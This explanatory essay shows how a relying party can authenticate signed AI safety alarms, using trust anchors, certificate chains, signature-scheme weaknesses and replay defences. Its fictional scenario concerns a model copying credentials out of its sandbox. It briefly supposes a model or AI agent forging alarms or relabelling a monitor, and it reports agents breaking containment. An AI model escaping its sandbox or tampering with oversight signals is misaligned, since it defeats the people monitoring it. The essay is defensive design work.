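# Trust anchors for AI safety signing keys: how the signer of an alarm is identified

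## What is a safety signing key, and what is a trust anchor?

A safety signing key is a private cryptographic key that a person or machine uses to sign messages about the safety of an AI system. These messages include evaluation results, approvals to release a model, orders to stop one, and alarms, which warn that an AI system may be dangerous and that someone must act. The signature lets the recipient, which security engineers call the relying party, check that nobody has altered the message and that it came from the holder of a particular key. The signature doesn't show whose key that is, so the relying party has to follow a chain of vouching back to a key it has already decided to accept, called the trust anchor.

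Larkfield, a fictional AI company, runs an automated monitor, a program that watches the company's models while they work. The monitor can raise an alarm on its own, and so can a staff researcher. Either alarm may go to four relying parties: Larkfield's safety officer, its board, an outside evaluator that tests the company's models, and a government regulator. One night all four receive a message that a model under test has copied login credentials out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it runs) and that the company should halt the test at once. The message carries the monitor's name, but a rival who wanted to waste a week of Larkfield's computing time could have typed that name, and so could a model with access to email. A manager who didn't want to halt a test could also dismiss a real alarm as a fake.

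### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a hash that looks unrelated. Signature schemes rely on the assumption that nobody has a practical way to find two different messages with the same hash.

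A key pair is two mathematically linked keys that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. This arrangement assumes that working out the private key from the public one would take more computation than anyone can perform.

To sign the alarm, the monitor's software computes the hash of the text and combines it with the monitor's private key. The result is the signature, a further string that travels with the message. To verify it, the safety officer's software computes the hash of the text that actually arrived, and then runs a calculation on that hash, the signature and the monitor's public key. Write *m* for the message, *H* for the hash function, *sk* for the private key and *pk* for the public key. Then, leaving aside details that differ between schemes:

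*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) = yes or no

If someone changed the message on the way, or signed it with some other private key, the answer is no.

The result of this calculation depends on which public key, *pk*, the safety officer uses. If an impostor gives her a different key and persuades her that it is the monitor's, the calculation will return yes for the impostor's messages and no for the monitor's. Certificates exist to assure her which key belongs to whom.

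A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name or role, for instance that *pk* belongs to Larkfield's automated monitor. A certificate authority, which can be an organization or a machine, checks who holds the key, then signs the certificate with its own private key and issues it. The safety officer therefore doesn't have to collect the public key of every monitor and researcher by hand. She needs only the authority's public key, which she can use to check their certificates.

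The recipient does need the right public key, though. Shirey (2007) points out in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work in the document series that also holds the internet's technical standards, that certificates are "unforgeable" only in a narrow sense. Anybody can make up a certificate in the monitor's name and sign it with some key. The recipient can detect the forgery only by checking the certificate against the true public key of the authority that supposedly issued it.

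### The trust anchor

The safety officer can get the authority's public key from another certificate, in which a higher authority vouches for the lower one. Large systems work this way. But the chain has to end at a key that no higher authority vouches for, and the relying party must either accept that key without further proof or reject it.

The standards describe this stopping point slightly differently. Shirey defines a trust anchor as "an established point of trust", usually based on the authority of some person, office or organisation, from which the checking of a chain begins. He notes that authors differ on whether the anchor is the public key, the certificate authority that owns it, or that authority's certificate. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) describes it as an authoritative entity, represented by a public key and data that limit what the entity is authoritative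 about. For most purposes, it is enough to define a trust anchor as a public key that a relying party accepts without further proof and from which all checking starts.

The root key is the private key at the top of the hierarchy. Whoever holds it signs the first certificate in the chain, and its public half serves as the trust anchor. (Shirey's glossary uses "root key" for the public half, so it pays to check which half an author means.)

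Larkfield has a root key. With it the company has signed a certificate for its safety certificate authority, and that authority has signed one for the monitor. The standard way to check such a chain comes from Cooper et al. (2008), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile*. Given a chain of *n* certificates, the relying party's software verifies the signatures along it and tests, among other things, that:

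- the trust anchor issued certificate 1;
- the subject of each certificate is the issuer of the next;
- certificate *n* is the one in question;
- every certificate was valid at the relevant time.

For the monitor's alarm, *n* is 2. The root issued the first certificate to the safety authority, the safety authority issued the second to the monitor, and neither certificate has expired. The regulator's software therefore accepts *pk* as the monitor's key and then verifies the alarm.

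Suppose an attacker generates her own root key, labels it "Larkfield Root", issues a certificate to a fake safety authority, and uses that authority to certify a fake monitor. Starting from her root, all the conditions hold and every signature verifies. Further calculation on the certificates can't show which company is the real Larkfield. The regulator is protected because its list of anchors includes the real Larkfield's root and not the attacker's.

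Cooper et al. treat the trust anchor as an input to the algorithm, like the date. The choice of anchor is "a matter of policy", and the steps are the same whichever one is chosen. IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2024), a draft standard on the keys at the top of the internet's domain name system, describes trust in an anchor as "assumed and not derived". Every later check depends on the anchor, and the software can rely on it only because it arrived by a trustworthy route outside the system, which engineers call an out-of-band procedure. In Larkfield's case, an official might visit the company, read the hash of the root's public key off a sheet of paper and compare it with the one on her own screen.

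A root certificate's own signature is not a reason to trust it. Root certificates are often self-signed, which means that the key in the certificate is also the key that verifies it. This shows only that whoever made the certificate held the matching private key, and the attacker also held the private key for her own certificate. The standard procedure does not treat a self-signed root certificate as part of the chain, but the certificate is one convenient way to deliver the trust anchor.

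Most people have never knowingly chosen a trust anchor, because the supplier of their browser chose for them. The browser comes with a file of anchors, which, as Shirey notes, users or their organisations can edit. Similarly, a regulator that installs whatever root a company sends it lets the company it supervises choose the anchor.

Larkfield's four relying parties do not all have to choose the same trust anchors. The board may accept the company's own root. The outside evaluator might accept that root for messages from the monitor but require a separate one for its own staff on the premises. A wary regulator might accept only certificates from an authority it runs itself. The standards allow all of this, and Shirey adds that a user who has found a chain valid may still distrust one of the authorities in it.

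The regulator can also accept a trust anchor with limits. Reddy and Wallace (2010), in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements*, describe the relying party's job as verifying the signature and enforcing the limits attached to the anchor. The regulator could accept Larkfield's root only for names inside Larkfield, so that nobody could use it to certify a key in the outside evaluator's name. Such limits reduce the damage from a bad choice of anchor, but the regulator still needs to choose well. Housley and colleagues consider the consequences of relying on a wrong public key similarly severe to those of having the anchor's private key stolen.

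### How safety reports travel today

AI companies already sign the software they ship, some sign the files that contain their models, and some AI agents sign their web requests so that sites can recognise them. Companies mostly send safety reports through web portals, email and accounts with passwords instead. A major reason is that the laws requiring these reports specify what a company must send, to whom and how fast.

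The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, if death or injury results;
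- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control over a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

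In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. A code of practice, which most of the large developers have signed, turns this into deadlines. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the staff of AI companies, set them beside the American ones:

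| Rule | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
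| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Article 73 of the AI Act contains a separate duty concerning AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. When the European Commission published draft guidance on this duty in September 2025, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026.

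SB 53 doesn't specify how the recipient should establish who sent a report. It requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The sender's identity is not on the list, though the Office is free to ask for it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that is open to both developers and members of the public. The official copy of the law ends with a time-stamped attestation by the Legislative Counsel that nobody has altered the document since its release, but the law doesn't require a similar attestation for reports.

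The European rules appear similar. Kodama and Chen say a report under the code contains the chain of events, the root cause, patterns found in monitoring and the corrective measures. None of these proves where the report came from. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the Commission's November 2025 template as a set of fields for the provider to fill in. Whistleblowers can use an online tool at the AI Office.

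The lack of a signature probably matters little for a report that is due in 15 days, because the regulator knows the company and can telephone. It matters more under the 24-hour rule, because the developer must then go to whatever authority suits the incident, which may be a police force that has never dealt with the company and has no contact there to call back. It matters even more when a report is forwarded, as SB 53 allows: the Office and the state's Attorney General can pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, federal bodies and other state agencies. A password login identifies the sender to the portal's operator but not to later readers, so a federal agency has to rely on the Office for the report's origin. A signature would stay with the report, and an agency that had accepted the company's trust anchor could check the signature without relying on the Office.

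SB 53 requires large developers to give the staff who handle these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously, and to send monthly updates to anyone who does. It does not specify how the company should verify that an anonymous report came from an employee.

Many alarms also fall outside the statutory channels, because three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require that harm has already happened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state found that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the large developers' industry body, favours voluntary channels for near misses and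 early warnings. An alarm like the one from Larkfield's monitor, about a model that has taken credentials but hurt nobody yet, would usually go to people who have no prescribed form for it and must judge for themselves whether it is real.

Companies' internal practices are hard to see. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It recorded "No information found" for all five. OpenAI did tell the institute that it has response plans, escalation thresholds and staff on call. Those measures cover what happens after somebody believes an alarm.

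Neither SB 53 nor the Forum's brief sets out a scheme for companies to sign their alarms. Anyone designing one has to reason from similar systems, such as the certificates behind secure websites, the signatures on software updates and the keys that manufacturers build into chips. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a software company that runs its own root wants its updates to get through, whereas an AI company may well prefer that a particular alarm did not.

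## What does a valid signature on an alarm prove?

Larkfield's regulator has received the alarm about the copied credentials, and her software has confirmed that the signature is valid. Whether she should order a halt depends on six claims, of which the signature proves only two.

| Claim | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the text | The signature |
| The holder of a certain private key signed it | The signature |
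| That key belongs to Larkfield's monitor | A chain of certificates that ends in a trust anchor |
| The monitor had authority to raise this alarm | A trust anchor, plus a statement of what the key may be used for |
| The alarm is fresh, and nobody is replaying an old one | A time and a number inside the signed text, which the recipient compares with her own clock and records |
| A model really did copy the credentials | No cryptography |

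Descriptions of signatures often conflate some of these claims. In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, standardised ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In its summary of the standard, NIST says that signatures authenticate "the identity of the signatory". *Security Considerations for ML-DSA* (Connolly, 2026) is stricter and leaves identifying the signatory to certificates or other means outside the scheme.

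A signature is meaningful only if the owner alone controls the private key, according to *Authenticity through Cryptographic Signing*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, an essay on the certificate business (PKI stands for public-key infrastructure), Ellison and Schneier (2000) doubted that many owners do, because most keys sat on ordinary computers, where a virus could also sign with them. They also objected to the word "non-repudiation", which NIST uses for the recipient's ability to show a third party that the claimed signer made the signature. In academic cryptography, they wrote, the term means only that nobody can break the algorithm and forge a signature. Vendors had brought the term into law, and under some American state statutes the owner of a certified key was responsible for whatever that key signed, no matter who used it. The regulator should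 take the monitor's signature to show only that somebody or something used the monitor's key on this text.

### A second key for the same signature

A signature is a string of numbers with no name in it. In several common schemes, more than one key could have made a given signature, so the signature alone doesn't identify the key.

The standard definition of a secure signature describes a game. A referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker may request signatures on as many messages as she likes, choosing each message after seeing the previous signature. She wins if she can then produce a valid signature on a message she never asked about. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The game has only one key pair, which the referee generates honestly. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers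 and colleagues, 2019) points out that nothing in the definition stops an attacker from making a second key pair under which an existing signature also verifies.

RSA, an old and still common scheme, shows how this can happen. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, a modulus *n* and an exponent *e*. Apart from some formatting, a signature *s* is valid for a hash *h* if dividing *s*^*e* by *n* leaves the remainder *h*. Suppose the monitor's key is *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, the alarm's hash is 13, and the signature is 7. The signature verifies because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. An attacker announces her own key, with *n* = 33 and *e* = 3. Since 343 is also 10 × 33 + 13, the monitor's signature verifies under her key too. She can work out the matching private key because she knows that 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so she couldn't find a modulus by trial and error. But she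 can choose the exponent too, so she picks a modulus for which the exponent she needs is easy to compute.

The attacker can now claim the monitor's signature as her own. This is not forgery in the sense of the game, because the monitor did sign the alarm and its signature still verifies under its own key. *Unknown Key-Share Attacks on the Station-to-Station (STS) Protocol* (Blake-Wilson and Menezes, 1999) describes how to use such a claim to attack a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. The attacker waits for the first party's signed message, makes a second key that fits the signature, registers it with a certificate authority, and replaces the first party's certificate with her own. The second party then thinks he shares the secret with her.

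An early version of the system behind Let's Encrypt, which issues website certificates automatically, had the same weakness. Applicants had to prove that they controlled a website by placing a signed challenge on it. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker could take a signed challenge that the real owner had left on the site, make a new key pair that fit the old signature, and obtain a valid certificate for the site.

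Someone could use the trick to get an alarm ignored, by registering a second key under the name of a test rig and then showing the board that the signature attributed to the monitor also verifies under that key. The trick could also make an alarm look stronger, by presenting it as two alarms from signers who seem to confirm each other.

Whether a second key is possible depends on the scheme. In the survey by Jackson and colleagues, both common forms of RSA allow one, and so does the older scheme DSA. Its successor ECDSA allows one if the signer may choose a starting value called the base point, but not if the base point is fixed in advance. Ed25519, a popular modern scheme, doesn't allow one. Schemes designed to resist quantum computers also differ. Cremers and colleagues proved that Dilithium, on which NIST based ML-DSA, excludes second keys, but found that the version of FALCON they examined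 did not.

Blake-Wilson and Menezes suggested putting the parties' identities inside the signed text, so that an attacker who claims the signature as her own has a text that names somebody else. This works against an attacker who can only change the key. Jackson and colleagues report that later researchers found she could often change the message as well, and apparently could do so in practice wherever the original attack was possible. She writes her own name into the text, computes the new hash, and looks for a key that makes the old signature valid for that hash.

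So Larkfield needs to name the signer in the text and use a scheme that prevents a signature from also verifying under a second key. ML-DSA does this by hashing the public key together with the message and signing the result. For schemes that lack this protection, Cremers and colleagues give a general conversion that adds one hash to the signature, and Fischlin, Mitrokotsa and Tomy (2025) give a similar one for signatures that several key holders make jointly.

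A dishonest signer can also produce one signature that is valid for two different messages. In ECDSA, the signer can do this by choosing both messages in advance and constructing a public key to fit them. With certain weak Ed25519 keys, one signature is valid for almost any message, though some software rejects such keys. A company that wanted to be able to deny a report later could send the regulator an alarming text and keep a harmless one for which the same signature is valid. The game does not cover this case either, because it assumes the key was made honestly. Dilithium does prevent a dishonest signer from making one signature valid for two messages.

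### What to put inside the signed text

The signature protects only what the signer has signed. If the time of the alarm stands in the email header and not in the text, anyone who handles the email can change it. Larkfield's monitor should therefore sign a text that contains at least these fields:

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Larkfield automated monitor, with the hash of its public key | Another party claiming the alarm |
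| Role | Live monitoring of models under test | A drill or a trial run passing for a real alarm |
| Time | 02:14 UTC, with the date | An old alarm passing for a new one |
| Sequence number | 418 | Counting one alarm twice, or missing one |
| Addressee | The regulator's duty officer | Someone forwarding an alarm as if it had been meant for the new recipient |

An attacker who has recorded one genuine alarm needs no skill to send it again every week, and the signature will verify each time. After a few pointless halts, the staff will learn to ignore the monitor. The sequence number prevents this if the safety officer's software keeps a list of the numbers it has seen and rejects repeats. Tracking signatures instead would be less safe, because in some schemes, including ECDSA, anybody can change a few bits of a signature and leave it valid, so the altered copy would look like a new alarm. According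 to Jackson and colleagues, the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox lost millions of dollars to an attack that exploited this.

Sequence numbers also reveal some suppressed alarms. If alarms 417 and 419 arrive but 418 doesn't, the safety officer can ask what happened to it. But she won't notice if alarms after the last one she received are suppressed, unless the monitor also sends a signed all-clear at regular intervals.

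The time in the text comes from the signer's clock, which the signer can set wrong on purpose. Every quarter, Riseup, a provider of email and other online services, signs a statement that it has received no secret legal demands. To show that the statement is recent, it includes a link to a news article from that day. Nobody could have known the article in advance, so the statement can't be older than the article. The regulator can get the same assurance more directly by sending the monitor a random number and asking it to sign the number together with the alarm.

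ML-DSA also has a separate field of up to 255 bytes, called the context string, that the signer and the recipient must agree on. If Larkfield uses one string for live alarms and another for drills, a drill message presented as live will fail the check. Connolly explains that the general purpose of the field is to stop anyone from using a signature made for one system in another.

Signatures don't help if recipients also accept unsigned alarms, since an attacker can alter a message and strip off its signature. The parties have to agree beforehand that alarms must be signed.

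### Names and authority

Suppose the next alarm comes from a person. The certificate chain is valid, and the name in the certificate is John Robinson. The outside evaluator knows a John Robinson at Larkfield, a careful engineer who wouldn't raise an alarm without good reason. Ellison and Schneier use this name to ask how many John Robinsons the certificate authority knows. The authority will have added something to tell them apart, perhaps an employee number, but the evaluator doesn't know her friend's number. The certificate may belong to a different John Robinson who joined last week.

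Ellison and Schneier trace the problem to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography and imagined a telephone directory with public keys in it. That might have worked for one department at Stanford, but not for New York City. According to the essay, certificates were sold on the argument that if you have a certificate, you know the keyholder's name, so you know who the keyholder is, and that is what you needed to know. Each step can fail, but the last is the most relevant to alarms, because a certificate authority that has correctly identified John Robinson may not know whether he is allowed to stop a test.

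A reader's reply, *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, agrees that vendors had oversold certificates but criticizes the essay for not offering a solution. The criticism is fair, but Ellison had helped write a proposed solution the year before. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) describes SPKI/SDSI, a system that drops the idea that everybody needs one globally unique name.

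They start from the premise that a program receiving a certificate has to decide whether to permit something, and a name alone is almost never enough to decide that. A name is useful for looking up what one already knows about somebody. This works in a small community, where people know a lot about each other, but on the internet the keyholder is often a complete stranger, so there is nothing to look up.

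SPKI/SDSI therefore separates naming from global identification. It uses local names, like those in a personal address book, which have to be unique only for the person who keeps the book. Users can chain these names. If the evaluator calls Larkfield's safety authority "Larkfield safety", and that authority calls one of its machines "night monitor", then "Larkfield safety's night monitor" picks out exactly one key for her, however many other machines are called "night monitor". When a computer needs a globally unique identifier, it can use the public key or its hash.

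For permissions, the system certifies the authority of a key directly. A conventional arrangement may need two certificates, one that gives a permission to a name and another that ties the name to a key:

permission → name → key

An attacker who corrupts the issuer of either certificate can get the permission. SPKI ties the permission straight to the key, and keeps the name separate for anyone who needs it later:

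permission → key → name

Only the link from permission to key has to meet the full security standard. The link from key to name has to be good enough for lawyers or investigators to use if something goes wrong, but a mistake in it doesn't give an attacker any permissions. Because these links are separate, a key can have the authority to raise alarms without the recipient knowing whose it is, so alarms can be anonymous.

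Permissions can pass down a hierarchy. Ellison and colleagues imagine a firewall in front of American military computers. If it relied on lists of names, it would need an enormous file, plus rules about who in the Army or Navy could edit each part. Permission certificates reduce this to one entry, which lets the Secretary of Defense delegate access. The Secretary delegates to subordinates, who delegate to theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to pass that permission on. Larkfield's regulator could similarly keep one entry, which lets Larkfield's safety authority decide which keys may raise alarms about Larkfield's models. The authority could give the monitor that permission without the right to delegate it. The certificate designers debated whether to include this ban on delegation, since a keyholder can always lend out the key or sign whatever a friend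 asks. They kept it on the assumption that people value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying.

SPKI/SDSI was published as an experimental specification, and its designers did not expect everyone to adopt it quickly. Larkfield can get much of the benefit from ordinary certificates, because their current version allows extra fields that can hold a permission. The issuer must then be competent to judge both the name and the permission, which is easier for a company's own safety authority than for an outside firm that sells certificates.

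Still, an alarm requires more than a firewall request does, because the evaluator has to check that the key has permission and then decide whether to believe the alarm. For that decision, she would like to know how often the sender has been right. She can keep that record under the key itself, without a global name for it, but the record is empty the first time she hears from a key.

### The Hawaii missile alert

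At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile, but the message came from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, which had the authority to send it.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The night-shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. At 8:05 the supervisor telephoned the day officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it wrongly included "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal chose the template for a live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together.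 The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests, and the officer clicked yes.

The agency's message then went through IPAWS, the federal alert system run by FEMA, which authenticates alerts from state and local authorities and delivers them. DHS OIG's *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that 1,030 authorities could send alerts at the time. Each had signed an agreement and applied for permission to send certain types of alert to a certain area. Hawaiian officials told the inspectors that the system had worked flawlessly that morning. FEMA staff said they had no way of telling whether an alert was a mistake. All of the six claims held except the claim that the message was true.

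The officer seems to have been sincere. Wiley's team could not interview the officer, and reserved judgement on a written statement that the officer had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". The FCC accepted this explanation in April in its *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018), which states that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real" (quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*). An honest signer with a well-guarded key can therefore still sign a false alarm.

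Authentication might have helped one step earlier. The officer acted on a telephone call that a colleague made in Pacific Command's name, and anybody could have made the same call. If the procedure had required a live warning to carry Pacific Command's signature, the recording would have failed the check regardless of what it said about drills.

A second person would probably have helped too. The other officers who had heard the recording knew it was an exercise, but no rule required the officer at the terminal to ask them. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), the state's own review, found that the software could not require two people's credentials and that only some shifts required a second person. The agency soon introduced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts.

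Correcting the alert took 38 minutes. The agency cancelled it at 8:12, but that only stopped further transmission and left the warning on people's screens. At 8:20 it announced on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. Nobody had prepared a correction for the alert system itself, and staff called FEMA for advice before sending one, although they didn't need its permission. The correction went out at 8:45. Hara concluded that the episode had severely damaged the public's trust in the agency and its warning systems.

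Larkfield should prepare in advance a signed retraction that quotes the sequence number of the alarm it withdraws, and should protect retractions at least as carefully as alarms. A forged alarm can halt a test, but a forged retraction could let a dangerous test continue.

### How much does it help to exclude forgeries?

Some illustrative figures show how far authentication can take the safety officer. Suppose that a real incident occurs on 0.1% of days. The monitor catches 90% of them, and on 1% of the other days it gives a false alarm. Forged alarms in the monitor's name arrive on 1% of days. Over 100,000 days she can expect:

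| Source | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Real incidents that the monitor catches (90% of 100) | 90 |
| The monitor's own false alarms (1% of 99,900) | 999 |
| Forgeries (1% of 100,000) | 1,000 |

If she can't tell forgeries from the rest, the chance that a given alarm is true is 90 / (90 + 999 + 1,000), or about 4%. If signatures let her discard every forgery, the chance rises to 90 / (90 + 999), or about 8%. About eleven out of twelve correctly signed alarms are still false, because real incidents are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary days produces far more false alarms than true ones.

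An alarm with an 8% chance of being true can still be worth acting on. With signatures, she gets about 11 false alarms for each true one, compared with about 22 without them. Halting the test for every alarm is worthwhile if catching an incident prevents more than 11 times the loss caused by a needless halt, or more than 22 times without signatures.

The figure for forgeries is also the least stable of the four, because an attacker chooses it. A rival who sent a forged alarm every day would push the chance that an alarm is true below 0.1%. Signatures would bring that chance back to 8%, however many forgeries the rival sent.

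To raise the share of signed alarms that are true much above 8%, Larkfield has to improve the monitor or add a second source. If the monitor gave false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary days, 47% of the signed alarms would be true. Larkfield could also run a second monitor with the same error rates as the first and act only when both raise an alarm. If their errors were independent, about 89% of the joint alarms would be true, but the pair would miss 19 incidents in 100, compared with 10 for one monitor. Two monitors that read the same logs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. An attacker who can make one alarm verify under two keys can also pass off a single monitor's alarm as a joint alarm.

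The calculation assumes that every genuine alarm arrives with a valid signature. If one in ten doesn't, perhaps because a certificate has expired, a rule to discard alarms without a valid signature would throw away 9 of the 90 genuine ones. The safety officer would do better to telephone the control room when such an alarm arrives.

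## How does an organisation tie a key to a person, a role or a machine?

The regulator's software accepts the monitor's key because two certificates connect it to Larkfield's root. Somebody at Larkfield had to know which machine was the monitor when arranging those certificates, and no later check would catch a mistake made at that point.

### Levels of the hierarchy

Larkfield keeps its root key offline, on a device with no network connection in a locked room, and uses it to certify a handful of intermediate authorities. The staff authority issues certificates to employees for everyday purposes such as email. The machine authority does the same for servers, and the software authority for the keys that sign programs and model files. The safety authority, which certified the monitor, issues certificates to the people and machines that may send alarms or stop orders. (Larkfield could also give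 safety a root of its own, which is mostly a question of who should control it.)

The intermediate authorities run on connected servers because they have to issue certificates every day. Below them are the individual signers, whose certificates last a week or less. Some made-up but plausible figures show how differently the levels use their keys:

| Key | What it signs | Signatures a year |
|---|---|---|
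| Root | Certificates for four authorities every five years, and a revocation list (certificates that recipients must no longer believe) every quarter | About 5 |
| Safety authority | A new certificate every week for each of 50 people and machines | 2,600 |
| Monitor | An all-clear every hour, and the occasional alarm | At least 8,760 |

Larkfield rarely uses the root key because each use takes it out of its safe and gives somebody a chance to copy it or to have it sign a certificate for the wrong key. If a thief steals the safety authority's key, Larkfield can use the root key to revoke that authority's certificate and certify a new one. No higher key can revoke the root, so if a thief steals the root key, every relying party has to replace its trust anchor by some other means.

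Short-lived certificates limit the damage if the monitor's key is stolen. A thief who copies the key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average before the weekly certificate expires, even if nobody notices the theft. But if the safety authority is down for more than a week, the monitor's certificate expires and genuine alarms from the monitor start to fail the check.

### Enrolment

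Enrolment is how a person or machine first gets a certificate. A new researcher's laptop generates a key pair and sends the safety authority the public key, her name, and a signature made with the new private key, which shows she holds it. The authority looks her up in the human resources records, and a colleague compares her face with her passport. For the monitor, the authority looks up the machine's serial number in the company's inventory, and the technician who installed it confirms it is the right machine. Then the authority signs the certificate.

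Cooper et al. require the authority to verify every part of any alternative name, such as an email or web address, that it puts in a certificate, but they let the authority decide how.

Suppose an impostor calls Larkfield's helpdesk, says she is the researcher and has lost her laptop, and asks for a new certificate tonight. If the helpdesk believes her, the real authority issues her a valid certificate for a key she controls. The chain leads to the real root, so the regulator can't detect the fraud by checking it. Larkfield's passport check doesn't help, because the caller avoided it. An enrolment system is therefore about as strong as its easiest route, which is often the one for replacing lost keys.

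Anyone who can edit the underlying records can, in effect, issue certificates. An engineer or an AI agent with write access to the inventory could relabel a test rig as the live monitor. Larkfield can make this harder by requiring two people to approve each safety certificate. It can also notify the researcher, at an address it already has for her, whenever anyone obtains a certificate in her name.

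### Checking one alarm, step by step

The monitor signs alarm 418 at 02:14 UTC on 3 November 2026 and attaches two certificates:

| Field | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Larkfield Root | Larkfield Safety Authority |
| Subject | Larkfield Safety Authority | night-monitor.safety.larkfield.example |
| Public key | The safety authority's | The monitor's |
| Valid | 2025 to 2029 | 2 to 8 November 2026 |
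| May issue certificates? | Yes, but not to further authorities | No |
| Limit on names below it | safety.larkfield.example | None needed |
| Permitted uses | Signing certificates and revocation lists | Signing alarms |

The regulator's software starts with the root's name and public key, the current time, and any limits she has set. As it works along the chain, it keeps track of which key should verify the next certificate and which name the next issuer should have. At the start, both are the root's. In the procedure of Cooper et al., it then makes these checks on certificate 1:

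1. The signature on the certificate verifies with the root's public key.
2. The current time falls within the certificate's dates.
3. The root hasn't revoked the certificate. The software usually learns this from the latest revocation list.
4. The issuer's name is the one expected, Larkfield Root.
5. The subject's names fall inside the permitted limits and outside any excluded ones.

Before moving to certificate 2, the software checks that certificate 1 belongs to an authority allowed to sign certificates. Without this check, any employee could use an email key to certify a monitor of their own. The software then adopts the limit on names from certificate 1, replaces the root's key and name with the safety authority's, and repeats the five checks on certificate 2. It now has a public key it can attribute to the monitor, and uses that key to verify the alarm.

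The limit on names allows any name made by adding parts to the left of "safety.larkfield.example", so the monitor's name passes and a name ending in "evaluator.example" fails. But the limit applies to only one kind of name, in this case web addresses, so a certificate that contained only an email address at the evaluator's office would pass. The regulator can close this gap by setting her software to reject every name of a kind that Larkfield doesn't use.

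If a lawyer runs the same checks in December, the chain fails because certificate 2 has expired. The standard allows software to check a chain as of a past date, but the lawyer then needs evidence that the monitor signed on 3 November, and the time in the alarm comes from the monitor's own clock. The regulator should check alarms on arrival and record the result, or Larkfield should have an independent service sign the time.

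### Keeping staff certificates away from stop orders

Larkfield's computing cluster has a control program that halts a model when it receives a signed stop order. One night, malware on John Robinson's laptop signs a stop order with his email key. His certificate comes from the staff authority, which the root has certified. The signatures verify, the certificates are in date and unrevoked, and his certificate names someone at Larkfield.

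The control program can still reject the order because of a certificate field called extended key usage. If this field is present, the key may serve only the purposes it lists, and Robinson's certificate lists only email. Any organisation may define new purposes, so Larkfield has defined one for alarms, one for stop orders and one for retractions. The control program checks Robinson's certificate for the stop-order purpose and doesn't find it.

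This works only if the control program requires the certificate to name the purpose explicitly. A certificate without the field is unrestricted, and a wildcard entry in the field permits any purpose. Cooper et al. allow a program to reject both kinds of certificate, and Larkfield's program should do so.

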